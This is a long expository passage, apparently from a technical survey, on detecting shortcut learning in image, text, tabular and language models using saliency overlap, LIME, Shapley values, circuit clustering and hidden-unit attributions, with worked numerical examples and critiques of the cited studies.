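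| Threshold | Salient pixels | IoU | Ground-truth coverage | Saliency coverage | Pattern if the prediction is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | Sufficient subset |
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Human aligned |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Context dependent |

The scores also depend on the attribution method. In tests on ImageNet vehicles, Boggust and colleagues found that methods that highlight connected areas often scored higher than methods that highlight scattered pixels. They therefore advise comparing scores only when the attribution method and the way of setting the threshold are the same. They also advise choosing the cut-offs for "high" and "low" based on the distribution of scores. This is sensible for sorting, but it means the scores have no absolute standard. Even a sound model has some images at the bottom of its distribution, so the analyst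 has to look at them to find out whether anything is wrong.

Lesion size causes a related problem when the number of salient pixels is roughly fixed, as it is with LIME's five strongest regions. If the five regions cover 5,000 pixels, a lesion of 500 pixels can't have a saliency coverage above 0.1, and a lesion of 20,000 pixels can't have a ground-truth coverage above 0.25. A model that relied entirely on the lesion could therefore appear to be context dependent on small lesions and to use only a subset of large ones. This may partly explain why the dermatologist saw images in which the model seemed to ignore important parts of the lesion.

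Small lesions are also more likely to have no overlap with the heatmap by chance. Suppose LIME divides a photograph into 50 equal regions and the five it marks as salient are random. The chance that all five miss the lesion is 90% if the lesion fills one region, 31% if it fills ten and 7% if it fills twenty. A filter for zero overlap will thus tend to return small lesions even if the heatmaps are noise. Comparing each image's overlap with the overlap expected by chance for a lesion of that size would correct for this.

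Boggust and colleagues mention the dependence on size in an appendix. They consider a fixed number of salient features acceptable if the annotated regions are of similar size, as in normalised medical images. Otherwise, they recommend a threshold based on the attribution values or on the model's behaviour. To set a threshold by the model's behaviour, the analyst adds features in order of importance until the model makes a confident prediction from those features alone. Features chosen this way also fit the word "sufficient" better. Boggust and colleagues used this method for the text examples but not for the melanoma model.

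Another option is to use no threshold. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) includes a score that adds up the saliency inside the regions marked by experts and divides it by the total saliency of the image. For the lesion in the table, the lesion pixels add up to 1,000 × 0.9 + 3,000 × 0.5 = 2,400 and the skin pixels to 4,000 × 0.3 = 1,200, so the score is 2,400/3,600 ≈ 0.67. Without a threshold, however, faint noise also affects the score. If another 40,000 skin pixels each have an attribution of 0.05, they add 2,000 to the total and the score falls to 0.43, although the heatmap would look almost the same.

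The paper uses this score alongside a thresholded version and a third measure, the share of the annotated boxes in which the heatmap highlights any clinically relevant part. The third measure suits images with several findings, because a model that uses one large finding and misses two small ones scores only a third of the maximum. But it doesn't penalise a model for also highlighting an artefact, so it can't replace the other two in a search for shortcuts.

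### Wrong and missing annotations

Low overlap can also mean that the annotation is wrong, as happened in Boggust and colleagues' study of beer reviews. Each review had scores between 0 and 1 for aspects such as appearance and aroma, and annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect. A network predicted the appearance score, and Boggust and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reviewer's score. The attribution method selected a small set of words that was enough for the network to reach 85% confidence.

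In most reviews, nearly all of the selected words were inside the marked sentences. The incomplete and incorrect annotations were among the sufficient context reviews, where the selected words were outside the marked sentences. In these reviews, the model may have used the right words, which the annotator had failed to mark. Other low scores were due to the model. In one example about aroma, it relied on the word "zilch", which the reviewer had used to describe the taste. Reviewers who like a beer's taste probably tend to like its aroma too, so words about taste can work as a shortcut.

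An analyst who filters skin photographs by overlap should check the lesion outline before attributing low overlap to the model. Sorting makes this fairly quick, because a bad outline is usually obvious on sight. Bad outlines can also hide a shortcut. If an outline mistakenly includes a plaster that the model relies on, the overlap will look good and the image will not appear among the suspicious ones.

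Boggust and colleagues concede that real-world datasets rarely include annotations, which limits their method, but they argue that understanding a model is important enough to justify collecting them. They suggest annotating a few images for general research and the whole dataset before using a model for a critical task. If each outline takes one minute, annotating 10,000 photographs would take about 167 hours.

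Annotating only a sample takes less work but can miss a rare artefact. Anyone with time to draw a few hundred outlines could instead read a few hundred heatmaps. However, the outlines can be reused for every later version of the model, whereas the heatmaps would have to be read again each time.

For images without annotations, Boggust and colleagues also made a version of the tool in which the user paints over a region. The program computes a heatmap for every class and lists the classes whose heatmaps overlap most with that region. In a photograph of an otterhound with a person, painting over the person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Painting over the hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", so the model may rely on hands to recognise these objects. The program works on one image at a time and the user must already suspect a region, so it is better for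 checking a suspected shortcut than for finding one nobody has thought of.

### Flagging suspicious images automatically

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, turned overlap into an automatic filter for Clever Hans behaviour. Their filter flags an image if it meets three conditions:

flagged images = {f_c > θ_c} ∩ {M_loc < θ_l} ∩ {M_faith > θ_f}

Here f_c is the model's output for class c, M_loc measures how well the heatmap locates the annotated object, M_faith measures how faithful the heatmap is, and each θ is a threshold. The thresholds select cases where the model is confident, the heatmap highlights areas away from the object, and there is some reason to believe the heatmap. Shared Interest has no comparable faithfulness condition.

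For M_loc, Li and colleagues used the pointing game, which is 1 if the heatmap's brightest pixel lies on the annotated object and 0 otherwise. They also proposed an alternative, which is the same ratio as saliency coverage but counts a pixel as salient if its value is more than half the heatmap's maximum.

M_faith is computed by starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the original pixels step by step, beginning with those the heatmap ranked highest. The score is the average rise in the model's output above its value for the blurred copy. Suppose that value is 0 and four steps raise the output to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The score is the average of all five values, including the initial 0, which is 0.64. With a worse ranking of the pixels, the output might instead go to 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, for a score of 0.28.

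They applied the filter to a ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with annotated objects. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients and adds them up. In some of the flagged PASCAL images, the network had identified a person from a horse or a motorbike. In COCO, it had identified tennis rackets from the court, baseball gloves from the player's outfit and skis from the ski poles.

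Li and colleagues also looked for errors that such cues would produce, and found images in which the network detected a person although there was only a motorbike. These images serve as a natural intervention test, since they contain the cue without the object. They support the explanation, but Li and colleagues show only a few chosen examples. They don't report how many images the filter flagged, how many of those were real problems, or which thresholds they used. Without these numbers, nobody can tell whether the filter would save an analyst much time.

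The result might depend on which attribution method produces the heatmaps. In their comparison, Grad-CAM and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes, had almost the same average faithfulness (0.430 and 0.434). Their brightest pixels were also on the object about equally often (75.4% and 75.0%). But on average 57.7% of Grad-CAM's salient area was on the object, compared with 21.7% of RISE's. If the analyst used saliency coverage as M_loc, the same threshold would probably flag far more images with RISE than with Grad-CAM for the same model.

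The faithfulness condition also has a weakness. A half-restored image is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output can jump for reasons unrelated to the heatmap. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, restoring a few more pixels raised the output for "aeroplane" from almost 0 to almost 1.

The filter also misses shortcuts that the model uses in addition to the object. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' aeroplane heatmaps, for example, the plane was much brighter than the padding, so the pointing game would have counted most of those images as hits.

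### Colourful plasters in the ISIC 2019 photographs

Li and colleagues could find motorbikes without riders in the PASCAL data, but some skin datasets lack the counterexamples needed for such a test. In ISIC 2019, a later and more varied collection of skin photographs, every picture with a colourful plaster next to the lesion belongs to the largest class, "melanocytic nevus", an ordinary benign mole. The dataset therefore has no photographs of a melanoma with a plaster on which to test a model. A model that has learned that plasters indicate a mole may overlook a cancer in a patient wearing a plaster.

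*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* investigated this without using lesion outlines. The paper took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the ISIC photographs. The official test set had no public labels, so the paper held back 10% of the training images, on which the network reached 82.15% accuracy.

As with the mannequin heads and shirt collars, they computed a direction in the network's activations for the plasters, added it to the activations for every image, and then applied the projection method. They recorded the average probabilities for the correct class and for "melanocytic nevus" at three layers:

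| Layer | Correct class: original, plaster added, after projection | Nevus: original, plaster added, after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.97, 0.38, 0.83 | 0.51, 0.00, 0.54 |
| Layer 4 | 0.97, 0.30, 0.96 | 0.51, 0.94, 0.52 |
| Layer 10 | 0.97, 0.11, 0.96 | 0.51, 0.94, 0.52 |

Adding the direction at the input lowered both probabilities, so it only disrupted the network's predictions. This is expected because plasters differ in colour and position, so no fixed pattern of pixels represents them all. Adding it at the two later layers pushed the network strongly towards "nevus", as expected if the network treats plasters as evidence for that class.

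The original value of 0.97 is much higher than one would expect from the test accuracy because the team computed these averages on the whole training set, and the network had been trained on most of those labeled images.

The averages for layers 4 and 10 are also hard to reconcile with each other. The original values imply that "nevus" is the correct class for about half of the photographs. If the probability of "nevus" averages 0.94 over all the photographs, the correct class can't average less than about 0.42, yet the reported values are 0.30 and 0.11. Perhaps the team gave every class equal weight in only one of the averages. The direction of the effect is clear, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

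The recovery is circular in the same way as for the mannequin heads. The team checked that the direction represents plasters using heatmaps of three unaltered nevus photographs with plasters. At layer 4, the direction responded partly to the nevus, and removing the direction sometimes made the network rely less on the nevus too. At layer 10, the direction responded to the plasters much more precisely, and the projection shifted relevance from the plasters to the nevi. The heatmaps are encouraging, but they cover only three photographs, and the team doesn't report how the projection changed the network's accuracy or the number of cancers it missed.

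This approach doesn't need the outlines, but somebody has to collect photographs with and without the artefact, and to do that they must know which artefact to look for. The team describes the plasters as a known problem of the dataset and reports no clustering of the ISIC heatmaps, so the experiment tests a suspected shortcut and doesn't show that SpRAy would have found it. The overlap filter could help identify the artefact, since an analyst who saw plasters in many of the zero-overlap images would suspect them and already have some examples.

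A more direct test would be to edit a plaster into photographs of melanomas and count how many the network then classifies as benign. The team preferred to work with activations because artefacts like plasters don't have a single appearance that can be pasted into every picture. But testing the network on a few dozen photographs edited with different plasters would measure the error that matters most to a patient, even if the direction in the activations were wrong.

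## Tallying the features of newsgroup posts and hospital records

The overlap scores for skin photographs require an outline of every lesion because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The pixel at row 40 and column 60 may show the lesion in one picture and a plaster in the next. Words and table columns are easier to aggregate because they have names. "Host" is the same word in every message, and the column "operating room" holds the same kind of information about every patient. If w_ij is the attribution of feature j in input i, a program can add up the scores of n inputs directly:

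T_j = |w_1j| + |w_2j| + … + |w_nj|

A word adds to the same total wherever it appears in a message, so a shortcut is still counted when its position changes. LIME's image patches differ from picture to picture, so their scores can't be totalled this way. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by features such as colour, but leave this for future work.

Feature names also make some shortcuts easy to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number was closely linked to the label. The link is hard to notice in the raw data, but anyone who sees "patient ID" near the top of a tally will know something is wrong.

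However, a feature's name isn't enough to tell how a model uses it. "Great" can be praise or part of "a great disappointment". Several features can also carry the same information. An attribution method may then divide the credit among them, so each ranks lower than the shortcut as a whole would.

### Header words in posts about religion

For their main text example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. It correctly classified 94% of new posts from the same collection. LIME, which estimates each word's influence by deleting words and measuring how the output changes, showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words come from the headers, the technical lines at the top of each post. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts,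 and 99% of those are in the atheism class. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often, which would not help with texts from elsewhere either.

The blog post *LIME* (2016) describes an intervention test on another classifier trained on these posts. For one post, the classifier gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57, and LIME attributed 0.26 of that to "Host" and "NNTP" together. Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as the attributions predicted. The test confirms the explanation for that post but doesn't show how many other predictions depend on the header.

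To measure how much the misleading words hurt the classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects. On these pages, they compared the original classifier with one trained on posts from which they had removed many of those words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on new posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

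Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful outside the newsgroups. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by their accuracy on new posts would have picked the wrong one.

### Choosing a few posts that cover the important words

A tally lists the important words but not the posts in which the classifier used them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore developed submodular pick, which selects a few complete explanations for a person to read. The number of explanations, B, depends on how much time the person has.

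The method first gives each word j an importance, the square root of its tally:

I_j = √T_j

The coverage of a set V of explanations is then

c(V) = sum of I_j over all words j that have a nonzero weight in at least one explanation in V

Each word counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. Finding the best set of B explanations would take far too long in a large collection. The program instead starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation i with the largest gain:

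gain(i) = c(V ∪ {i}) − c(V)

Suppose there are three posts and all weights are 1. "Host" occurs in two explanations, so its importance is √2 ≈ 1.41. Every other word occurs in only one explanation, so its importance is 1.

| Post | Words in the explanation | Gain at the first step | Gain at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | host, re | 2.41 | already chosen |
| 2 | host | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | god, church | 2 | 2 |

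The program picks post 1 and then post 3, which together cover all four words. Post 2 adds no new words once "host" is covered. A third of the time, a person who drew two of the posts at random would get posts 1 and 2 and see no sign that the classifier also uses religious words.

Coverage is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a given explanation never increases as the set grows. The greedy procedure therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

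The square root gives rare words a better chance of being shown. A word with a weight of 1 in each of 100 explanations has an importance of 10, so it counts 10 times as much as a word with that weight in a single explanation, rather than 100 times. But common words still take priority. Six explanations of six words each can show at most 36 different words, so a shortcut that affects only a handful of posts may be missed. The coverage formula also applies the same rule to "host" and "god", so the reader has to decide which words are legitimate.

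### Picked and random explanations in user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They compared explanations from the original and cleaned classifiers side by side, for six posts with six words per explanation, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. Each method of choosing the posts had 100 workers.

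With LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick, 89% of the workers preferred the better classifier (95% confidence interval about 81% to 94%). Workers who saw explanations of random posts did considerably worse, but still did well overall.

Random posts probably worked fairly well because the shortcut is common. If 22% of posts contain "Posting", six random posts will all lack it only about 23% of the time, and the other header words offer further clues. The study therefore doesn't show how much submodular pick helps with a shortcut that appears in 1% of the inputs. The workers could also compare the model with a better one, which made their task easier than auditing a single model.

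In another experiment, workers tried to improve the original classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten workers each saw ten explanations of up to ten words, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then examined each of these ten classifiers, and five more examined each of the next fifty, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the religious web pages rose, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

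Over the three rounds, each chain of workers removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. Three rounds can show at most 300 different words, and submodular pick avoids repetition, so its workers had more words to reject. The higher number alone therefore doesn't show that the choices were better, and the accuracy on the web pages is better evidence. The workers also largely agreed with each other. Of the 200 words, at least half of the workers chose 174, and all of them chose 68.

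### Separating genuine words from spurious ones

In these studies, people judged every word themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) automated part of this work in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. They call a word genuine if it causally affects the label, as "good" does in a film review, and spurious if it only correlates with the label, as "Spielberg" might if most reviews of his films are favourable.

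They took BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it further to label reviews as positive or negative. One classifier was trained on 67,349 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, and another on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products.

The method first tallies attention scores, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the representation BERT uses to compute its answer. For every occurrence of a word, the program multiplies its attention score by the probability of the predicted label, and adds a minus sign if that label is "negative". For example, "Spielberg" might have an attention score of 0.3 in a review that the model classifies as positive with a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 in one that it classifies as negative with a probability of 0.8. The signed products are 0.27 and −0.08, and their average is about 0.10.

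The program then divides each word's average by the total for the whole vocabulary to get I, and adjusts it for how often the word occurs (c):

importance = log(I) − λ / log(1 + c)

The second term keeps words that occur only a few times from reaching the top by chance. With λ = 4, a word that occurs once loses about 5.8 and a word that occurs 100 times loses about 0.9. This penalty is sensible, but it also pushes rare shortcuts down the list. The top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlapped by only 56%, although Wang and colleagues describe the results as not very sensitive to λ.

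Attention doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction, so every word in a review that the model classifies as positive receives a positive score. A word that often appears next to "terrific" can therefore rank highly even if it has no influence on the prediction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not accurately reflect how a model works. They repeated the analysis with integrated gradients, a method closely related to Expected Gradients, and found a similar share of shortcuts among the top words.

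To separate genuine words from spurious ones, the researchers ran the same model on a second dataset. They rescaled the importance scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one set from the other. The difference should be small for "great", which matters for both films and restaurants, and large for "Spielberg", which matters only for films. However, this comparison can mistake a genuine word for a spurious one if the word belongs to only one subject. "Delicious" is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive, but it rarely occurs in film reviews.

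Wang and colleagues tried to filter out words like "delicious" by replacing each suspected word with synonyms and measuring the change in accuracy. A synonym should work about as well if the word is genuine, but the prediction may change if the model has only memorised a link between that word and the label. In one review, a customer complained that a product had not kept home-made bread fresh. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

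Synonym tests can mislead because few words are interchangeable. The altered review was no longer grammatical, and another example replaced "iPhone" with "ipod", a different product. The model may have reacted to the odd wording. Replacing unimportant words in the same reviews would be a useful control, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays.

For the evaluation, three crowdworkers looked at each word in some of its sentences and said whether it determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they judged to be shortcuts:

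| Reviews | After the tally | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp, mostly restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The synonym test helped most with the film reviews, but even there about two-thirds of the remaining words were not shortcuts. The kitchen list was mostly words such as "utensils" and brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart.

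For these percentages, crowdworkers judged whether a word should determine the sentiment, not whether the model relied on it. "Utensils" therefore counts as a shortcut even if deleting it would never change a prediction. The percentages also don't measure how many shortcuts the method missed, because nobody had a complete list.

Wang and colleagues did have a list of expected shortcuts for a collection of short biographies, where the task was to tell surgeons from other physicians. Other researchers had kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians to encourage models to rely on gender, so the list consisted of twelve gendered words, such as "mr." and "she". Six of them were among the top ten words, and nine were among the top fifty.

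Masking the shortcuts during training raised accuracy on film reviews from 71.5% to 72.8% for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews, and from 73.1% to 74.1% for one trained on electronics reviews. In the other four combinations of training and test subjects, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

For the biographies, masking the gendered words during training reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues consider the resulting model fairer, but the gap shrank mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men also fell slightly. When they masked the words in both the training and test texts, overall accuracy was 97.3%, close to the original 97.5%, and the gap was still 4.6 points. Either the model hardly needed these words or it used others that also indicate gender.

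*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) does not require a second dataset. It compares each word's nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation before and after training for the task. If "Spielberg" moves close to words of praise during training, the model has probably learned to treat the name as praise.

### Shapley values for every patient

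Tables are even easier to tally than texts because every patient has the same columns, even if some values are missing. *Explainable AI needs formalization* distinguishes global methods, which give a feature such as age one score for the whole model, from local methods, which score it separately for each patient. Collecting the local scores of all patients can show both the overall pattern and the exceptions.

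Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, developed ways to aggregate explanations across a dataset for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The journal version is *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees* (2020). Their program, TreeExplainer, uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, so its results contain no sampling noise. It is also much faster than methods that treat the model as a black box. For one of their smaller datasets, such a method would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce precise estimates.

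Lundberg and colleagues trained one model to predict the risk of death from 79 features of 14,407 Americans. Doctors examined these people between 1971 and 1974, and researchers followed them until 1992. Researchers usually summarise such a model with a bar chart of each feature's average absolute Shapley value. Lundberg and colleagues instead drew summary plots, with one row per feature and one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is the person's Shapley value for that feature, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low.

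The dots matter because an average combines how strong an effect is with how common it is. Suppose an abnormal blood test raises the predicted risk by 2 units in 1% of people and has no effect on the rest, while another feature shifts everyone's risk by 0.02 units. Both have an average absolute value of 0.02 and get equally long bars. In the summary plot, the blood test has a tail of dots far to the right, while the other feature's dots are all close to zero.

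Many of the medical tests in the mortality model had tails like this, nearly always towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long. They used the plots to study risk factors, not to look for shortcuts. But a column such as "patient ID" or "ward" would stand out in the same way if it strongly affected the prediction for a few patients.

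They also clustered people by their Shapley values, which resembles SpRAy but uses table columns in place of pixels. Clustering the raw data would require deciding how many kilograms count as much as a year of age, whereas Shapley values are all in the units of the prediction. Each cluster contained people for whom the model predicted similar risks for similar reasons.

Researchers disagree about how much such sums mean. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a hospital study that used TreeExplainer, lists as one of the method's strengths that explanations can be combined consistently across predictions. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) objects that even a single explanation may explain little. If TreeExplainer divides a predicted mortality rate of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, a doctor still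 doesn't know why these numbers are right, or why adding them makes medical sense. The objection matters less for finding shortcuts, because the analyst mainly wants to know which columns the model uses.

### Following a model's errors over time

Lundberg and colleagues' most practical example explains a model's errors instead of its predictions. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual value. Shapley values can divide it among the features:

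loss with all features = loss with no features + φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_M

A negative φ means that the feature made the prediction more accurate, and a positive φ means that it made it less accurate.

Suppose an operation takes 120 minutes, and the model uses only the type of operation and the room:

| What the model knows | Predicted minutes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 400 |
| Type of operation | 115 | 25 |
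| Room | 90 | 900 |
| Both | 105 | 225 |

The type lowers the error by 375 if it comes first and by 675 if it comes after the room, so its value is the average, −525. The room raises the error by 500 if it comes first and by 200 if it comes after the type, so its value is 350. The two values add up to −175, which is the change in error from 400 to 225. The model with both features has a lower error than the one with neither, even though the room makes this prediction worse.

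Lundberg and colleagues applied this to 147,000 hospital procedures between June 2012 and May 2016, with 2,185 features each. Their model predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room. They trained it on the first year and then simulated its use over the next three, plotting each feature's contribution to the loss over time. Three of these plots revealed problems:

| Feature | What the plot showed | Cause |
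|---|---|---|
| Operating room 6 | A sudden change two-thirds of the way through the data | The researchers had deliberately swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 |
| General anaesthesia | A spike shortly after the training period | A temporary fault in the configuration of the electronic records |
| Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | A gradual rise until the feature made predictions worse | New technology and staffing had changed how long a treatment for it took |

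The overall error curve did not reveal the swapped rooms. If, for example, 5% of procedures take place in the two rooms and the swap raises their squared error by 10%, the overall error rises by only 0.5%, which normal variation can easily hide. The plot for room 6 shows only that feature's contribution, so the change is much clearer.

The swap shows whether the method can find a known fault. The anaesthesia fault and the change in atrial fibrillation are stronger evidence, because nobody had noticed either before. The researchers also traced both to causes outside the model, so they did not rely on the attributions alone.

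Of the three problems, only the one with atrial fibrillation resembles a shortcut. The feature predicted the duration correctly during training and stopped doing so when conditions changed. But unlike a source tag on a horse photograph, it was sensible to use at the time. The other two problems were errors in the data that reached the model.

This kind of monitoring would also miss many shortcuts. If a misleading feature in a hospital's records keeps predicting the outcome at that hospital, its contribution to the loss will look normal for as long as the model is used there. The method also needs the actual outcomes. A hospital knows how long an operation took on the same day, but it might have to wait twenty years for the outcomes that the mortality model predicts.

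Someone also has to look at the plots. A test for drift at the usual 5% level would flag about 109 of the 2,185 features by chance. The drift for atrial fibrillation, with a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, was far too strong to be chance. A fault that affected a few dozen procedures might be much harder to tell from a false alarm.

### Clustering attributions in language models

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) applied a similar idea to the connections between a language model's internal components. Each connection is the same for every prompt, so its scores line up across prompts like the columns of a table. But its name is much less helpful to an analyst, because a layer number doesn't show what the model used the way "operating room" does.

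Researchers usually average each connection's score over all the examples of a task and keep the highest-scoring connections, which form a circuit. To test a circuit, they disable the rest of the model and measure how much of the model's performance remains, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The score can be negative if the circuit does worse than the fully disabled model.

Rai and colleagues first showed that this average can conceal two different strategies. In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared circuits for addition and for questions about which object is in which box:

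| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks hardly worked on each other's examples, but the circuit from the mixture worked well on both tasks. It consisted almost entirely of connections from the two separate circuits. A circuit's high score therefore doesn't show that the model handles every example the same way.

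To separate the strategies, Rai and colleagues clustered the examples before averaging. For each example, they marked the smallest set of connections that accounted for 99% of the total attribution. They compressed each list of marks, which had up to about a million entries, to 20 numbers and grouped the compressed lists with k-means. They then found a circuit for each group.

On three datasets that mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the clustering divided two tasks into seven clusters, some of which also matched different versions of a task. Random groups showed no such pattern.

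Differences within a task were harder to find. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences that mentioned two people and sentences that mentioned three. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, which is the clearest sign of different strategies. The clustering largely separated the variants in all seven, and in four the resulting circuits also clearly specialized in different variants. For the remaining pairs, the results were not consistently better than those from random groups. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the automatic method created too many.

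Rai and colleagues used the clusters only to separate tasks and variants of tasks that they had constructed, and did not look for shortcuts. An analyst could try the same method on prompts with the same correct answer, look for a group that the model answers on an unusual basis, and then edit out whatever those prompts have in common. But such a shortcut would distinguish prompts within a single task, where the clustering was least reliable.

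## Grouping decisions by hidden features when the artefact has no fixed position

Rai and colleagues could compare prompts by the connections inside a language model because every prompt runs through the same connections. Photographs also run through the same hidden units of an image network, even when their pixels have nothing in common, so comparing decisions by hidden units helps when an artefact's position varies. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so if a logo is at the top left of one photograph and the bottom right of another, the two decisions look unrelated. A heatmap also shows only where the evidence was. If it is bright on a round red sticker, the network may have used the colour, the shape or the lettering.

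Attributing the decision to hidden units helps with both problems. In a convolutional network, the usual unit is a filter, which responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. LRP gives filter c a relevance R_c(p) at each position p, and adding these up gives one number per filter:

R_c = sum over all positions p of R_c(p)

Moving the pattern changes which terms in the sum are large but barely changes the total. Each decision becomes a list with one number per filter, and a program can average, cluster or rank these lists.

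Suppose a network labels three pictures "truck". LRP divides a score of 6 among the four quarters of each picture, or among three hidden units:

| Picture | Top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right | Logo unit, wheel unit, headlamp unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1: logo at the top left | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 0 |
| 2: logo at the bottom right | 0, 0, 1, 5 | 4.8, 1.1, 0.1 |
| 3: headlamp at the top left | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 5 |

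Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists that are proportional and 0 for two lists with no overlap. Pictures 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0 when compared by pixels, and pictures 1 and 3 have a similarity of 1. The values are 0.999 and 0.04 when the pictures are compared by hidden units, so a clustering program would group the two logo pictures together.

The table names the units, but in a real network they only have index numbers. Working out what each one responds to takes most of the labour.

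### Bird feeders in the hummingbird class

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) screened all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts. It calls a feature harmful if the feature alone makes a network predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the network predicts a hummingbird whenever a feeder appears, but it may do no damage if the network only treats it as extra evidence for a hummingbird.

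They attributed decisions to the last hidden layer. This is easy because the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations:

score = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_D a_D + b

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, w_j is its weight for the class, and b is a constant. The product ψ_j = w_j a_j is unit j's exact contribution. The network, a ResNet50, has 2,048 units in this layer.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the lists ψ of all its training images. PCA finds the directions in which the lists vary most. If some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder and others don't, the units that respond to feeders rise and fall together, which can produce a direction of its own. If v is a direction of length 1 and ψ̄ is the average list for the class, the component contributes

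α = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_D) × ((ψ − ψ̄) · v)

to the score of an image. The contributions of all components add up to the difference between the image's score and the class average. Suppose there are two units, and an image's contributions exceed the average by 2 and 1. With the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the components contribute 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which add up to 3.

To see what a component represents, the researchers looked at the five training images with the highest α. They also generated an image by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise α. Generating images this way works well only with a network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes designed to cause errors. With an ordinary network, the result would be meaningless noise. For one hummingbird component, the generated image showed a feeder and no bird.

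Because nobody can inspect 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, the program generated images for only the 128 components with the largest variance and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A machine-learning researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mostly showed something other than the object, the five training images all contained that thing, and the heatmaps were bright mainly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

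A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% show part of one. Since a feeder can hang anywhere in the picture, averaging the heatmaps would dilute its signal.

### Photographs of the shortcut without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues tested the shortcuts on real photographs that show the suspected feature but not the object. Such photographs contain no editing traces that could affect the network. To find candidates, they sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α. For some features they also searched the photo-sharing site Flickr.

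Four networks, three of them without adversarial training, agreed on many of the mistakes. They labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", and eucalyptus and other plants "koala". They predicted "hummingbird" even for some feeders with a bee on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

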